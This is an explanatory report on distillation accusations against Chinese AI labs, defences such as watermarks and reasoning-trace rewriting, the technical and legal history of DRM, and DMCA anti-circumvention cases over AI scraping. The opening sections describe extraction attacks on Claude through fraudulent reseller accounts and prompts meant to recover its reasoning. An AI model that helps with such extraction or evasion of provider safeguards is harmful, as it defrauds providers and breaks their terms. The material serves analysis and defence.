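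Access records can show that a company collected answers, but not that it trained on them or how much it gained. A radioactivity test could help fill that gap, especially since several of the accused labs publish the weights of some models. But the February exchanges took place before Anthropic announced its text watermark in August.

None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Alibaba didn't answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who called distillation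 a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, as Anthropic also says, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

Outside researchers raised a better objection in July, after US officials claimed that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3. Shen reports that the researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some credited the model's own technical innovations. In September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither this advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale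 distillation.

### Access, contract and mark

Anthropic responded in February almost entirely with access controls. It tightened account verification, built software to recognise suspicious request patterns, and shared technical indicators with other labs and cloud companies. It announced no lawsuit. The contract made the conduct a violation and gave Anthropic grounds to close accounts, but it is hard to enforce against whoever is behind a fraudulent account.

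Banning accounts slows distillers but doesn't stop them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The February totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit strict enough to stop distillers would also annoy ordinary customers.

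Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. *Watermark Basins* (2026), which proposes a way to detect distilled models, lists this among the existing defences, along with monitoring requests and restricting what the service returns. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites a model's written reasoning so that models trained on it learn less, and finds that the effect is larger for stronger student models. But users may try to recover reasoning that a provider withholds or alters. Anthropic says that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

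A watermark can't prevent any of this, and its value as evidence is uncertain. Tamim and Khan conclude that the text watermarks they tested don't meet the standard courts require, even for the easier task of detecting a mark in the text itself rather than in a model trained on it. A trace in a student model's weights suggests that watermarked text was in the training data, but doesn't show how it got there. A developer who scrapes the web will collect plenty of chatbot text without breaking any promise.

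Access controls can't stop a distiller from buying other people's conversations. In September, Anthropic reported that some labs had bought users' transcripts from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to close than direct access. The buyer has no account for the provider to ban and may never have accepted its terms. A watermark in the wording would remain in the transcripts, but the provider could detect it only by obtaining them, unless the watermark is of a kind that models trained on the transcripts inherit.

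## The technical record of copy protection

For about forty years, film and music companies have sold their work to people they couldn't supervise, and their protection systems have mostly failed in one of two ways. Either somebody extracted a secret, such as a decryption key, from a device that had to contain it, or somebody recaptured the film or song while a device was playing it. For films on disc, extracted secrets did far more of the damage, although recapture, known as the analog hole, is commonly believed to have defeated DRM.

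### A signal that confused video recorders

From the mid-1980s, the company Macrovision protected films on videotape by putting strong voltage pulses in lines of the analog television signal that never appear on the screen. The pulses did not affect most televisions. But a video recorder sets its recording level automatically, and the pulses made it set the wrong level, so the picture on the copy kept swinging between bright and dark.

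People could defeat Macrovision without stealing a secret, because cheap boxes sold as "video stabilizers" removed its pulses and some older recorders never reacted to them. US law addressed the weakness in recorders by requiring new ones, from April 2002, to include the circuit that the pulses upset. The system also blocked some legitimate copying, because some DVD recorders misidentified the unsteady signal of a worn home-movie tape as Macrovision's and refused to copy it. It still stayed in use for as long as videotape did, probably because most people didn't own a stabilizer and couldn't yet download a film instead.

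### Secrets inside the player

DVDs went on sale in 1996 with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted the film. Every licensed player had to contain a key, and all players of one model shared the same keys. In 1999, programmers recovered a key from a software player and released DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs. CSS keys were also only 40 bits long, so a computer of the time could search all of the roughly one trillion possibilities.

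CSS had lasted about three years, but that figure overstates its strength. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, points out that the break came very soon after better compression, storage and bandwidth made it practical to share films online. Before that, few people had much reason to break CSS.

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), introduced on high-definition discs in 2006, corrected the main faults of CSS. Its keys were 128 bits long, each player had its own set, and studios could make new discs that a compromised player's keys wouldn't open. But a player program on a PC has to hold a key in memory to use it, and the PC's owner can inspect that memory. Hobbyists did so, and unprotected films were circulating by January 2007. A single key published in February opened every AACS disc released up to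 then.

The licensing body revoked the keys of two popular player programs that April, and their users had to install updates to watch new films. Hobbyists broke the next version on 17 May, five days before its first discs officially went on sale. They broke a later version on the day of its release, while two others lasted about six months. Revocation worked as designed, but it often protected new discs only very briefly.

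HDCP encrypts the signal on the cable between a player and a screen. AACS LA's *Adopter Agreement* (2022), which makers of disc players sign, requires a player to confirm that HDCP encryption is running and that no attached display is on a list of revoked devices. In September 2010, somebody published HDCP's master key, from which anyone can calculate valid keys for new devices. The list can't block a newly calculated key, because that key isn't on it yet. Nobody has publicly established how the master key was obtained, but cryptographers had warned in 2001 that it could be worked out from the keys of about 40 devices.

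Streaming services now rely mainly on Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. The service encrypts the film, and a server sends the key to the viewer's device on request. The safest devices handle the key and the picture in hardware that ordinary software can't read, while others rely on software alone. Services limit their losses by sending the best picture only to well-protected devices. AnandTech, a hardware review site, reported in 2012 that Netflix's standard-definition streams played on many platforms, but its high-definition streams required protection at every stage of playback.

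The software-only versions of streaming copy protection have the same weakness as PC disc players. In January 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan announced that he had recovered the key from Widevine's software-only version after a few evenings' work. Unlike a disc, a streaming service can refuse a compromised device at once, because each viewing starts with a request to a server, but this doesn't affect films the device's owner has already copied.

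### Whether the analog hole defeated DRM

| System | In use from | How it failed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrovision | mid-1980s | Filters cleaned the signal before it reached the recorder | Recapture |
| CSS | 1996 | DeCSS unlocked the discs in 1999 | Extracted secret |
| AACS | 2006 | Hobbyists found keys within a year, and again after updates | Extracted secret |
| HDCP | early 2000s | Somebody published the master key in 2010 | Extracted secret, which allowed recapture |
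| Streaming DRM | about 2010 | Researchers and copiers extracted keys from weaker devices | Extracted secret |

The film industry worried about recapture. In 2002 and 2003, it publicly discussed laws to prevent digital recorders from recording analog signals that seemed to come from commercial films. The AACS contract includes an "analog sunset", a schedule for restricting players' analog outputs.

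An episode from July 2006 suggests that copiers cared less about recapture. Some licensed disc players for Windows let users save a perfect still of any frame with the screenshot key. In principle, software could have captured a whole film this way, but no such copy is known to have appeared before the makers blocked it. Within months, people had extracted decryption keys, which made the method pointless. Someone with the key gets an exact copy of the compressed film as fast as the drive can read it, while recapture is usually slower or loses quality.

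Copiers often used recapture when they had no disc to unlock. They used camcorders to record films still in cinemas. According to Biddle and colleagues, anyone with a television subscription and an analog capture card costing about $100 could record programmes and share them.

This is evidence about which route copiers preferred when they had a choice. If the keys had never leaked, they would have used recapture instead, and a decent recording is good enough for many viewers. The analog hole therefore limits what even perfect encryption could have achieved, and DRM achieved much less than that because keys leaked. Recapture matters much more for signed metadata on AI content than it did for DVDs, because the user already has the unencrypted picture and needs no key.

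### The SDMI challenge

Watermarks for music and films failed in other ways. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, wanted portable players to refuse pirated songs. Stereophile's *SDMI Phase One Products Will Use Verance Watermarks* reported that SDMI had chosen a watermark from the company Verance for the first phase. For the second phase, SDMI wanted players to reject marked songs that had been compressed, because people swapped compressed files online. This apparently required two marks, a sturdy one that would survive compression and a fragile one that compression would damage. A song with only the sturdy mark would be suspect.

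In September 2000, SDMI invited the public to break six candidate technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, it supplied an unmarked song, the same song with the mark, and a second song, also marked. Contestants had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded, and they could use an online checker to see whether they had succeeded.

*Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, describes how their team from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks allowed, without documentation or the software that embedded and detected the marks. The checkers confirmed every result. The team gave up a share of the prize money because accepting it required signing away the right to publish, and when they decided to publish, they received a legal threat.

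The main dispute was about sound quality. Craver and colleagues report that their results for one watermark passed a later test by SDMI's expert listeners, but acknowledge that debate remained about whether their methods had damaged the music. They were confident that with more marked songs they could reduce the distortion to the level the watermarks themselves caused. They didn't get to show this, though it is plausible. They expected one of their successful alterations to sound no worse than the marking done by another candidate watermark.

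In some respects, the contest was harder than real copying would have been. A real copier could have studied a working player for as long as they liked and, unlike contestants, could have tried to repair the fragile mark instead of removing the sturdy one. The contest did not meaningfully test the other two technologies, which were meant to stop people from compiling songs from different CDs. One checker rejected even the correct examples that SDMI had supplied, and the other came without any music to examine. SDMI suspended its work in 2001 without adopting any of the six technologies.

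The contestants had a matched pair of marked and unmarked recordings and a detector they could query, which made their task easier. Google's threat model for SynthID-Image covers attackers with the same advantages. An AI provider can usually withhold the matched pair, since the unmarked version of a generated picture never has to leave its servers. It can also withhold the detector, which SDMI couldn't do because every player sold had to contain one.

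Today's neural watermarks are very different from SDMI's, so four failures in 2000 are weak evidence that any particular one would fail now. They are better evidence for outside testing, because a handful of outsiders with three files per watermark found weaknesses in three weeks that the developers had missed or hadn't disclosed. Google's engineers chose the 30 edits in their own benchmark, and SDMI's experience is a good reason to hold a contest as well.

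### Cinavia

Verance later developed Cinavia, a film audio watermark that reached the market in 2010. It was designed to survive compression and re-recording through a microphone. Part of its strength comes from carrying very little information, which gives the detector far more evidence for each bit. On Blu-ray discs, Cinavia carries about three bits every 15 seconds, or 0.2 bits per second. KeyBound, a recent speech watermark, carries 16 bits per second, 80 times as many.

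A few bits are enough to tell a player what kind of soundtrack it has. Cinavia then works like this:

1. The player searches the soundtrack for the mark while the film is running.
2. If it finds the mark used for cinema releases, it stops the film, since no home player should have that soundtrack.
3. If it finds the mark used for home releases, it checks whether the disc has the AACS protection that the original had.
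4. If the protection is missing, it mutes the sound.

Ganesh (2012), in *Cinavia DRM*, tested this for AnandTech on a PlayStation 3. The console muted two re-encoded copies of Blu-ray films, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes. It stopped the third file, a five-minute clip from a camcorder recording made in a cinema, within seconds. The clip's sound was so noisy that it had probably come through a microphone. Three files are a very small sample, but the third result is impressive because playing sound through a loudspeaker and recording it again defeated most of the nine watermarks in the *SoK* comparison.

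Cinavia worked only on players that checked for it. The AACS contract required makers of Blu-ray players to include this check, but only in models submitted for certification after 1 February 2012. A copied film with the watermark intact still played normally on a PC with the free program VLC, or on a $40 media player. Ganesh argues that pirates had already moved from discs to files, so Cinavia was effective only in the unlikely case where the viewer was a fraud victim who had bought a counterfeit Blu-ray believing it was genuine.

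Ganesh plainly dislikes Cinavia, but later reporting supports the main point. TorrentFreak's *Samsung Faces $1.3m Lawsuit Over Cinavia Anti-Piracy Tech Licensing Fees* (2020) notes that software players tend not to detect the mark, so it doesn't affect most pirates, although owners of consoles and disc players still complained about it regularly. By 2019, discs had also shrunk to 10% of the film and home-entertainment market. Cinavia was nonetheless widely deployed. Verance's own undated product page, *Cinavia*, says that more than 300 million devices have the technology and that it protects half of Hollywood's output.

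The Cinavia watermark itself survived rather well. In early 2013, software companies found ways to stop some players from reacting to it, but the watermark remained in the sound. That August, one company described a program that cut out the marked stretches and then tried to fill the audible gaps. Removing the watermark still damaged the soundtrack more than three years after Cinavia's release.

Honest users also had to adapt. Cinavia's *How can I use professional content in my own home movies* advises people to use no more than ten minutes of professional video at a time, with at least ten minutes of other video before the next piece. AACS LA lets studios put the mark in films they first distribute through systems such as Widevine or FairPlay, but warns that if a customer lawfully copies such a film to an unprotected disc, a licensed player could refuse to play it. In that case, the player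 would detect the mark correctly but wrongly treat the copy as unauthorized.

Cinavia's history suggests that AI marks will fare poorly if they depend on companies that are reluctant to install detectors. Biddle and colleagues observed in 2002 that a watermark detector makes a device strictly less useful to its owner than a rival product without one. That is true of a detector that blocks films, but many people want to know whether a picture is AI-generated, so a detector that tells them could make a browser or phone more attractive. Social platforms have a weaker incentive, since labels help users more than they help the platforms, and Indicator's audits found many AI posts without labels.

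### One unprotected copy

Biddle and colleagues gave the best-known argument for why DRM would fail. They assume that some users will always be able to get a popular work in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to each other. The result is the darknet, their name for all the networks through which people share copies. Once a single unprotected copy enters it, everyone else can get the work without breaking the protection.

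A calculation shows how quickly this defeats a strong system. Suppose that only one buyer in a million is able and willing to unlock a film, and that five million people buy it. The chance that none of them does so is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%.

The more successful the film is, the more certain the leak becomes.

AI marks are an exception to this arithmetic in one important respect. If one user in a million strips the mark from a picture, about five pictures in five million lose it and the rest keep it. The proportion does not depend on popularity.

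The darknet argument applies fully when many people share the same picture. Someone who wants to spread a fake photograph of a politician has to remove the mark only once, and a million reposts will then lack it. AI marks are therefore better for describing ordinary output in bulk than for catching the single fake that matters most.

The argument also applies to tools. Biddle and colleagues call a system "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns by defeating one copy works on all the others, and they note that the darknet distributes such methods as readily as films. DeCSS spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. A program that reliably removed an AI watermark would spread in the same way. Each user would still have to run it on each picture, but that might take only seconds. A generator with public weights is more exposed, because one person can delete the code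 that adds the mark and publish a version whose output has no mark to remove.

The paper's forecast about watermarks was partly wrong. It predicted that if governments required watermark detectors in computer hardware, the detectors would be "ineffective within days of deployment". It argued that simple changes could remove every known watermark, and that all the detectors would probably share a secret key that someone would extract. Cinavia lasted for years, but it did not test this prediction, because people with copied films could choose a player without a detector and had little reason to attack the watermark.

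Their warning about shared keys still applies to AI. Google and OpenAI run their detectors on their own servers, so users can query them but can't inspect them. The browser extension that Collomosse and Parsons describe would put a detector on every reader's computer, which is convenient but would also let people study it.

Biddle and colleagues were more hopeful about marks that identify the buyer of each copy. The film industry calls these forensic watermarks, and *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* distinguishes them from Cinavia because they help trace a leak afterwards rather than stop playback. The seller can keep the detector and its key private, so a copier can't be sure that the mark is gone. AI text watermarks with private detectors have the same advantage. Buyers can still badly damage a forensic watermark by pooling several differently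 marked copies, and an accusation based on a statistical match may be hard to prove.

### What held

Game consoles have often resisted copying better than disc players. Sony's PlayStation 3 went nearly four years before its owners had a practical way to run copied games, and Microsoft's Xbox One went more than a decade without a widely used one. But researchers published a serious flaw in the Nintendo Switch's chip about a year after its launch. A console maker designs the hardware, approves all the software and can ban a modified machine from online play. The analog hole also doesn't help anyone copy a game, because a recording of someone playing it can't be played as a game.

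Online games go further by running part of the program on the publisher's servers, so a copy of the player's part is useless alone. A chatbot works the same way. Users can screenshot every answer without obtaining the model, although a competitor can reproduce some of its abilities through distillation. Server-side control is the strongest protection AI companies share with game publishers, but it doesn't protect answers that have already left the server.

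Live broadcasts fall in between. Biddle and colleagues explain that satellite broadcasters change their keys every few seconds, which makes a stolen key useless almost immediately unless thieves can pass keys on just as fast. That protects the keys, but a subscriber can still film the screen and stream the match. A recording loses most of its value when the match ends, though, so a control that only slows copiers down for two hours is enough.

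Delay was a realistic aim for films too. AnandTech reports that many people in the industry saw DRM as a way to slow pirates, and that an industry panel in 2011 compared it to locking a car that a well-equipped thief could still steal. Some versions of AACS lasted six months, which would have covered the period when a new disc sells best. Another lasted five days, which would have covered little more than a disc's first weekend. A fake news picture also does much of its harm early. A watermark that survives the first day of screenshots and reposts can help a fact-checker correct the story while people are reading it, even if someone removes the watermark a month later.

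## What anti-circumvention law did in the courts

By the mid-1990s, film and record companies expected people to break whatever copy protection they used, and they asked governments to make breaking it illegal. In December 1996, the member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted two treaties, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Both require countries to provide legal remedies against circumventing the technical measures that protect works and against removing rights management information, such as an author's name or the terms of use attached to a song. Neither treaty mentions the tools used for circumvention, so each country had to decide whether to ban those too.

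### Sections 1201 and 1202

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which added sections 1201 and 1202 to US copyright law, banned circumvention tools as well as acts of circumvention. Section 1201 distinguishes access controls, such as the encryption on a DVD, from copy controls, such as the Macrovision pulses that spoiled copies of videotapes.

| | Bypassing it yourself | Supplying tools that bypass it |
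|---|---|---|
| Access control | Banned by section 1201(a)(1) | Banned by section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not banned by section 1201 | Banned by section 1201(b) |

Because someone with lawful access to a work may be entitled to copy parts of it, Congress did not ban people from bypassing copy controls. But few people can bypass them without a tool, and the law bans selling such tools.

According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court’s Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, a tool is illegal if its makers designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial purpose, or if its sellers market it for circumvention. Lawful uses alone therefore don't protect a tool, though they often do under ordinary copyright law.

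Under the DMCA, a measure "effectively" controls access if people ordinarily need some information or process, authorised by the copyright owner, to reach the work, even if the protection is weak. The federal judge Stefan Underhill wrote that it would make the DMCA "nonsensical" to treat a measure as ineffective because somebody can get around it (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2022). In 2007, a Finnish court ruled that DVD encryption was ineffective because anyone could download a program that broke it, but an appeals court overturned the decision.

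Section 1202 forbids intentionally removing copyright management information, such as a title, an author's name or licence terms, when the person knows or has reason to know that the removal will help or hide infringement. This largely excuses accidental removal during conversion. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software dropped the metadata from their pictures of houses during processing. They lost because they couldn't show that the company knew this would assist infringement. An AI provenance mark also might not count as copyright management information.

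The European Union's 2001 directive distinguishes less sharply between access controls and copy controls, and bans circumvention of both. It also requires member states to make sure people can still benefit from certain copyright exceptions. In a 2014 case about Nintendo consoles, the EU's Court of Justice added that legal protection against circumvention must be proportionate, and that national courts should consider what people actually use a circumvention device for.

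### Companies that sold or published copying tools

Eight film studios brought the first major case over DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs. They sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted it online. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order that he remove the program and stop linking to copies elsewhere. Corley argued that code is speech and that people need unlocked films for fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism. The judges agreed that code is speech, but found that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. They also held that fair use does not guarantee anyone the best method of copying, and noted that a critic could still film the screen while the DVD played.

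The analog hole thus helped the law survive. The judges treated it as an option still open to lawful users, while the film industry saw it as a defect to fix. Eight years later, the industry itself suggested that teachers use it.

321 Studios sold programs for making backup copies of DVDs. A federal judge in California stopped the sales in 2004, and the company closed within months. RealNetworks was more cautious: it had a licence to decrypt DVDs, and its program RealDVD saved films to a hard drive with the encryption intact and an extra lock added. A judge blocked that product too in 2009, and RealNetworks abandoned it in a settlement.

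RealDVD's failure shows how the law strengthened contracts. A company that builds a disc player without a licence is probably making an illegal circumvention tool, so it accepts the licence's conditions. Film companies used these conditions to get HDCP and Cinavia into players, although no statute mentions either. AI companies don't have this leverage over browser and phone makers, because any program can display a watermarked picture without decrypting anything.

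### Printer cartridges and garage doors

Companies with little interest in copyright soon began using section 1201. Lexmark's printers ran a check that rejected other manufacturers' toner cartridges, and Static Control sold a chip that passed the check. Lexmark claimed the check controlled access to the printer's copyrighted software. It won at first but lost on appeal in 2004, because anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

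Saylor (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts, reviews this line of cases in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*. To explain why a measure that blocks one route but leaves another wide open isn't an access control, he quotes the appeals court's comparison with a house that has a lock on the back door but none on the front.

Chamberlain, which made garage-door openers, sued Skylink for selling a remote control that worked with them. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, rejected the claim in 2004. It held that circumvention breaks the law only if it has some connection with copyright infringement, and it found no such connection when customers opened their own garage doors.

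The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, refused to require such a connection in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned software that automatically played the online game World of Warcraft. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* explains that Blizzard's measure counted as an access control for the parts of the game on its servers, but not for the parts already on players' computers.

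Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, report that courts remain split on whether circumvention must be connected to infringement. If that connection is required, an AI company whose training is fair use has a good defence; otherwise, it could win on fair use and still be liable for how it got the files.

### Researchers and exemptions

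The team that defeated the SDMI watermarks was due to present its paper in April 2001 but withdrew it after the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) warned that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers then sued for the right to publish. They presented the paper that August, after the RIAA said it had never intended to sue them.

In July 2001, the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after he gave a talk in Las Vegas on the weaknesses of Adobe's e-book protection. A jury acquitted his employer in 2002. Neither episode ended in a judgment against a researcher, but the threats still discouraged publication. The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced in 2001 that he had broken HDCP but would not publish how, because he feared prosecution when he travelled to the United States. Work that people decided not to do or not to publish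 is hard to count, so the total effect on research is unknown.

Section 1201 contains narrow permanent exceptions for encryption research and security testing, and provides for further exemptions through a review every three years. According to the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, the ban on bypassing access controls doesn't apply to users of a class of works if the ban harms their ability to use those works lawfully, or probably will within three years. The Librarian of Congress decides which classes qualify, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Exemptions have covered film clips for teaching, phone unlocking, repairs and security research. University researchers won one in 2021 for text and data mining. The Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) says the group had worked with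 them on that cause.

An exemption covers only the person who bypasses the control and doesn't legalise the sale of tools. A lecturer may lawfully unlock a film for a class but have no lawful supplier of the software needed to do it. Each exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

In the review that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption that would let them bypass safeguards to test generative AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour without risking a lawsuit. The Justice Department supported protection for this kind of good-faith research. The Register recommended refusal because the obstacles that researchers described, such as suspended accounts and restrictive terms of service, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't have removed them. The Librarian agreed. The Register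 accepted that the research was important and suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An exemption can't oblige a company to reopen an account. But a researcher deciding whether to publish has to consider every possible legal claim, so removing one could have helped even though the others remained. The next regular review is due to finish in 2027.

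A security researcher and a hardware engineer challenged section 1201 as a whole, arguing that it violates the First Amendment because it suppresses fair use. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge, according to Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rejects DMCA Constitutional Challenge* (2024), which fiercely criticizes the outcome.

### Attempts to close the analog hole by law

Section 1201 generally doesn't require manufacturers to design a product to respond to any particular protection measure, provided that the product isn't itself a circumvention tool. As an exception, Section 1201(k) gave makers of analog video recorders 18 months to ensure that their machines responded to a single existing technology, Macrovision's signal. In return, rights holders could not use the signal to stop people recording ordinary television broadcasts, which was the kind of recording viewers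 cared about most.

Later, broader mandates failed. In 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the broadcast flag, a marker in digital television signals that would trigger copying restrictions in receivers. New receivers were to comply with it from July 2005. Libraries and consumer groups sued, and in May 2005 the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. It held that the FCC could regulate transmissions, but not what a device does with a programme after receiving it.

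The flag also had a technical gap. It was data accompanying the digital broadcast, and a receiver could still send the picture to a recorder through an ordinary analog cable, which didn't carry the flag. The Digital Transition Content Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in December 2005, was meant to close this gap. It would have required devices that turned analog video into digital files to detect and obey two signals, one of which was hidden in the picture itself so that it would survive the conversion. Critics objected that the public couldn't inspect the hidden signal's specification without paying and signing a confidentiality agreement. The bill never left committee.

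American law never required general-purpose computers or cameras to recognise protected films. It also leaves unclear whether recording a film as it plays counts as circumvention. The Copyright Office hasn't settled the question for screen-capture software offered for copying films after lawful decryption, so since 2012 some of the exemptions for film clips have covered that software in case using it is circumvention.

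### Whether copying stopped or moved

Critics of section 1201 argue that it moved copying elsewhere. After the *Corley* order, hundreds of websites still carried DeCSS. VideoLAN, the French organisation behind the media player VLC, distributes a free library that decrypts DVDs. Some American software projects omit the library but work with it once a user installs it. SlySoft sold disc-copying programs from Antigua until it shut down in 2016. Within weeks, some of its developers were selling an updated version under another name.

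The pattern was similar for stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of an online stream. In October 2020, the RIAA had GitHub remove youtube-dl, a free program that can download YouTube videos. GitHub's *Yout amicus* (2023) explains that the company reversed the decision after developers protested and it received new information about how the program worked. Other programmers have since extended youtube-dl into yt-dlp. In May 2025, the AI music company Suno disclosed in a lawsuit that it had used these tools to download recordings from YouTube, as Saylor recounts. The record industry was suing Suno, which had included the recordings in its training data.

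Section 1201 was never likely to eliminate DVD-copying programs, but it probably kept copying out of the products most people use. Apple's iTunes has copied music CDs since 2001, which is easy because ordinary CDs aren't encrypted. Apple never added the same function for encrypted DVDs, although free programs had shown that it was feasible. The remaining technical difficulty was small, so the law and the DVD licence are the likeliest explanation. DVD copying in iTunes would have reached far more people than a French code library does.

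Section 1201 can also hurt a commercial service without a court judgment. The RIAA sent Google notices against Yout, a site for saving YouTube streams, and Google removed many of its links from search results. Yout's operator said the removals significantly reduced the site's advertising revenue (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*).

The RIAA, which represents the record industry, also argues that licensed services need this protection. Its *Appellee Brief* (2024) in the Yout case contends that stream-ripping undercuts ad-funded streaming, since a listener with a saved copy has no reason to return and hear the ads. That is plausible for an individual listener, but it doesn't show that licensed services grew because of the law. They also offered convenience, large catalogues and low prices, and they became popular in the same years that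 courts were closing copying services.

Much of this evidence fits both accounts because they answer different questions. Section 1201 may have greatly reduced the number of people who unlock discs but barely changed the number who watch unlicensed films, since one unlocked copy can supply everyone else. The number of companies that closed is not a measure of either group.

One way to test whether closing a tool suppresses stream-ripping or displaces it would be to follow the tool's users afterward. Suppose a ripping site with a million users shuts down, and 850,000 of them switch to other ripping sites, 100,000 move to licensed services and 50,000 give up. Traffic to the site has fallen by 100%, but stream-ripping has fallen by only 15%. That would be mostly displacement, since suppression would mean that most users stopped or paid.

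Researchers could also compare countries that adopted anti-circumvention laws in different years. If the laws worked, unlicensed copying should fall soon after each one took effect, relative to countries without such a law. The comparison would have to account for the arrival of licensed services and faster connections. It would also have to cover all unlicensed copying, including downloads of files unlocked abroad, because a fall in domestic unlocking could mean only that people had switched to those downloads.

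### Stream-ripping claims against AI companies

Section 1201 was long a minor issue in lawsuits over AI training, but Chambers counts more than twenty cases by May 2026 about automated downloading from YouTube and other sites. The section appeals to plaintiffs partly because they may not have to prove that training infringes copyright, and courts generally don't require them to have registered their works. Damages also run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a million downloads would come to between $200 million and $2.5 billion if each counted as a separate act.

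Most of the YouTube cases concern a measure called the rolling cipher. According to the record companies' complaint against Suno, each video has a page address, which the viewer sees, and a file address, which YouTube encrypts by a method that changes periodically. The complaint alleges that Suno used software to get around the encryption and download the files.

Suno replies that anyone can watch YouTube for free, so the cipher controls copying, not access. The distinction could decide the case, because section 1201 doesn't ban the act of bypassing a copy control. Saylor wasn't persuaded that free viewing settles the matter. He observed that, by Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. The question is whether the ordinary way of watching a video goes through the cipher. He let the record companies add the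 claim in August 2026.

Other judges have ruled similarly. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that the music generator Udio failed in April to have such a claim dismissed. Video creators have also defeated motions to dismiss by Snap, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), and by Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* and *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* report that judges refused to dismiss suits against ByteDance and Runway.

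These rulings are weaker than the number of victories suggests. At this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Saylor says it isn't yet clear whether the downloading tools bypass the cipher or use a key that YouTube issues to every viewer, which might not count as circumvention. Yout lost in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and Connecticut. The appeal was still undecided when TorrentFreak reported on it in spring 2026. If the Second Circuit decides that the cipher only controls copying, the New York claims against Udio and Runway would be much weaker, though courts in Massachusetts and California could still disagree.

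AI companies might avoid the question of circumvention through recapture, which means recording a video as it plays in YouTube's own player. Someone who does this does not access the video's encrypted address. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators, the defence suggested that screen recording could explain the disputed footage. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports that the judge let the claim over ripping go ahead even though the public could watch the videos freely. Recording a million ten-minute videos in real time would take one computer about 19 years, but a thousand computers could do it in a week. Whether recapture would count as circumvention is unsettled, and it would still break YouTube's terms and might infringe copyright.

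### Scraping websites

Many publishers use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a section 1201 claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI over such a file, comparing it to a keep-off-the-grass sign. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. A machine-readable "do not train" signal is also a request, so ignoring one is probably not circumvention in the United States either.

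A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, blocks automated visitors instead of just asking them to stay out. A California court held in 2007 that one could be an access control. Chambers wonders whether that holding will last as AI agents learn to solve CAPTCHAs.

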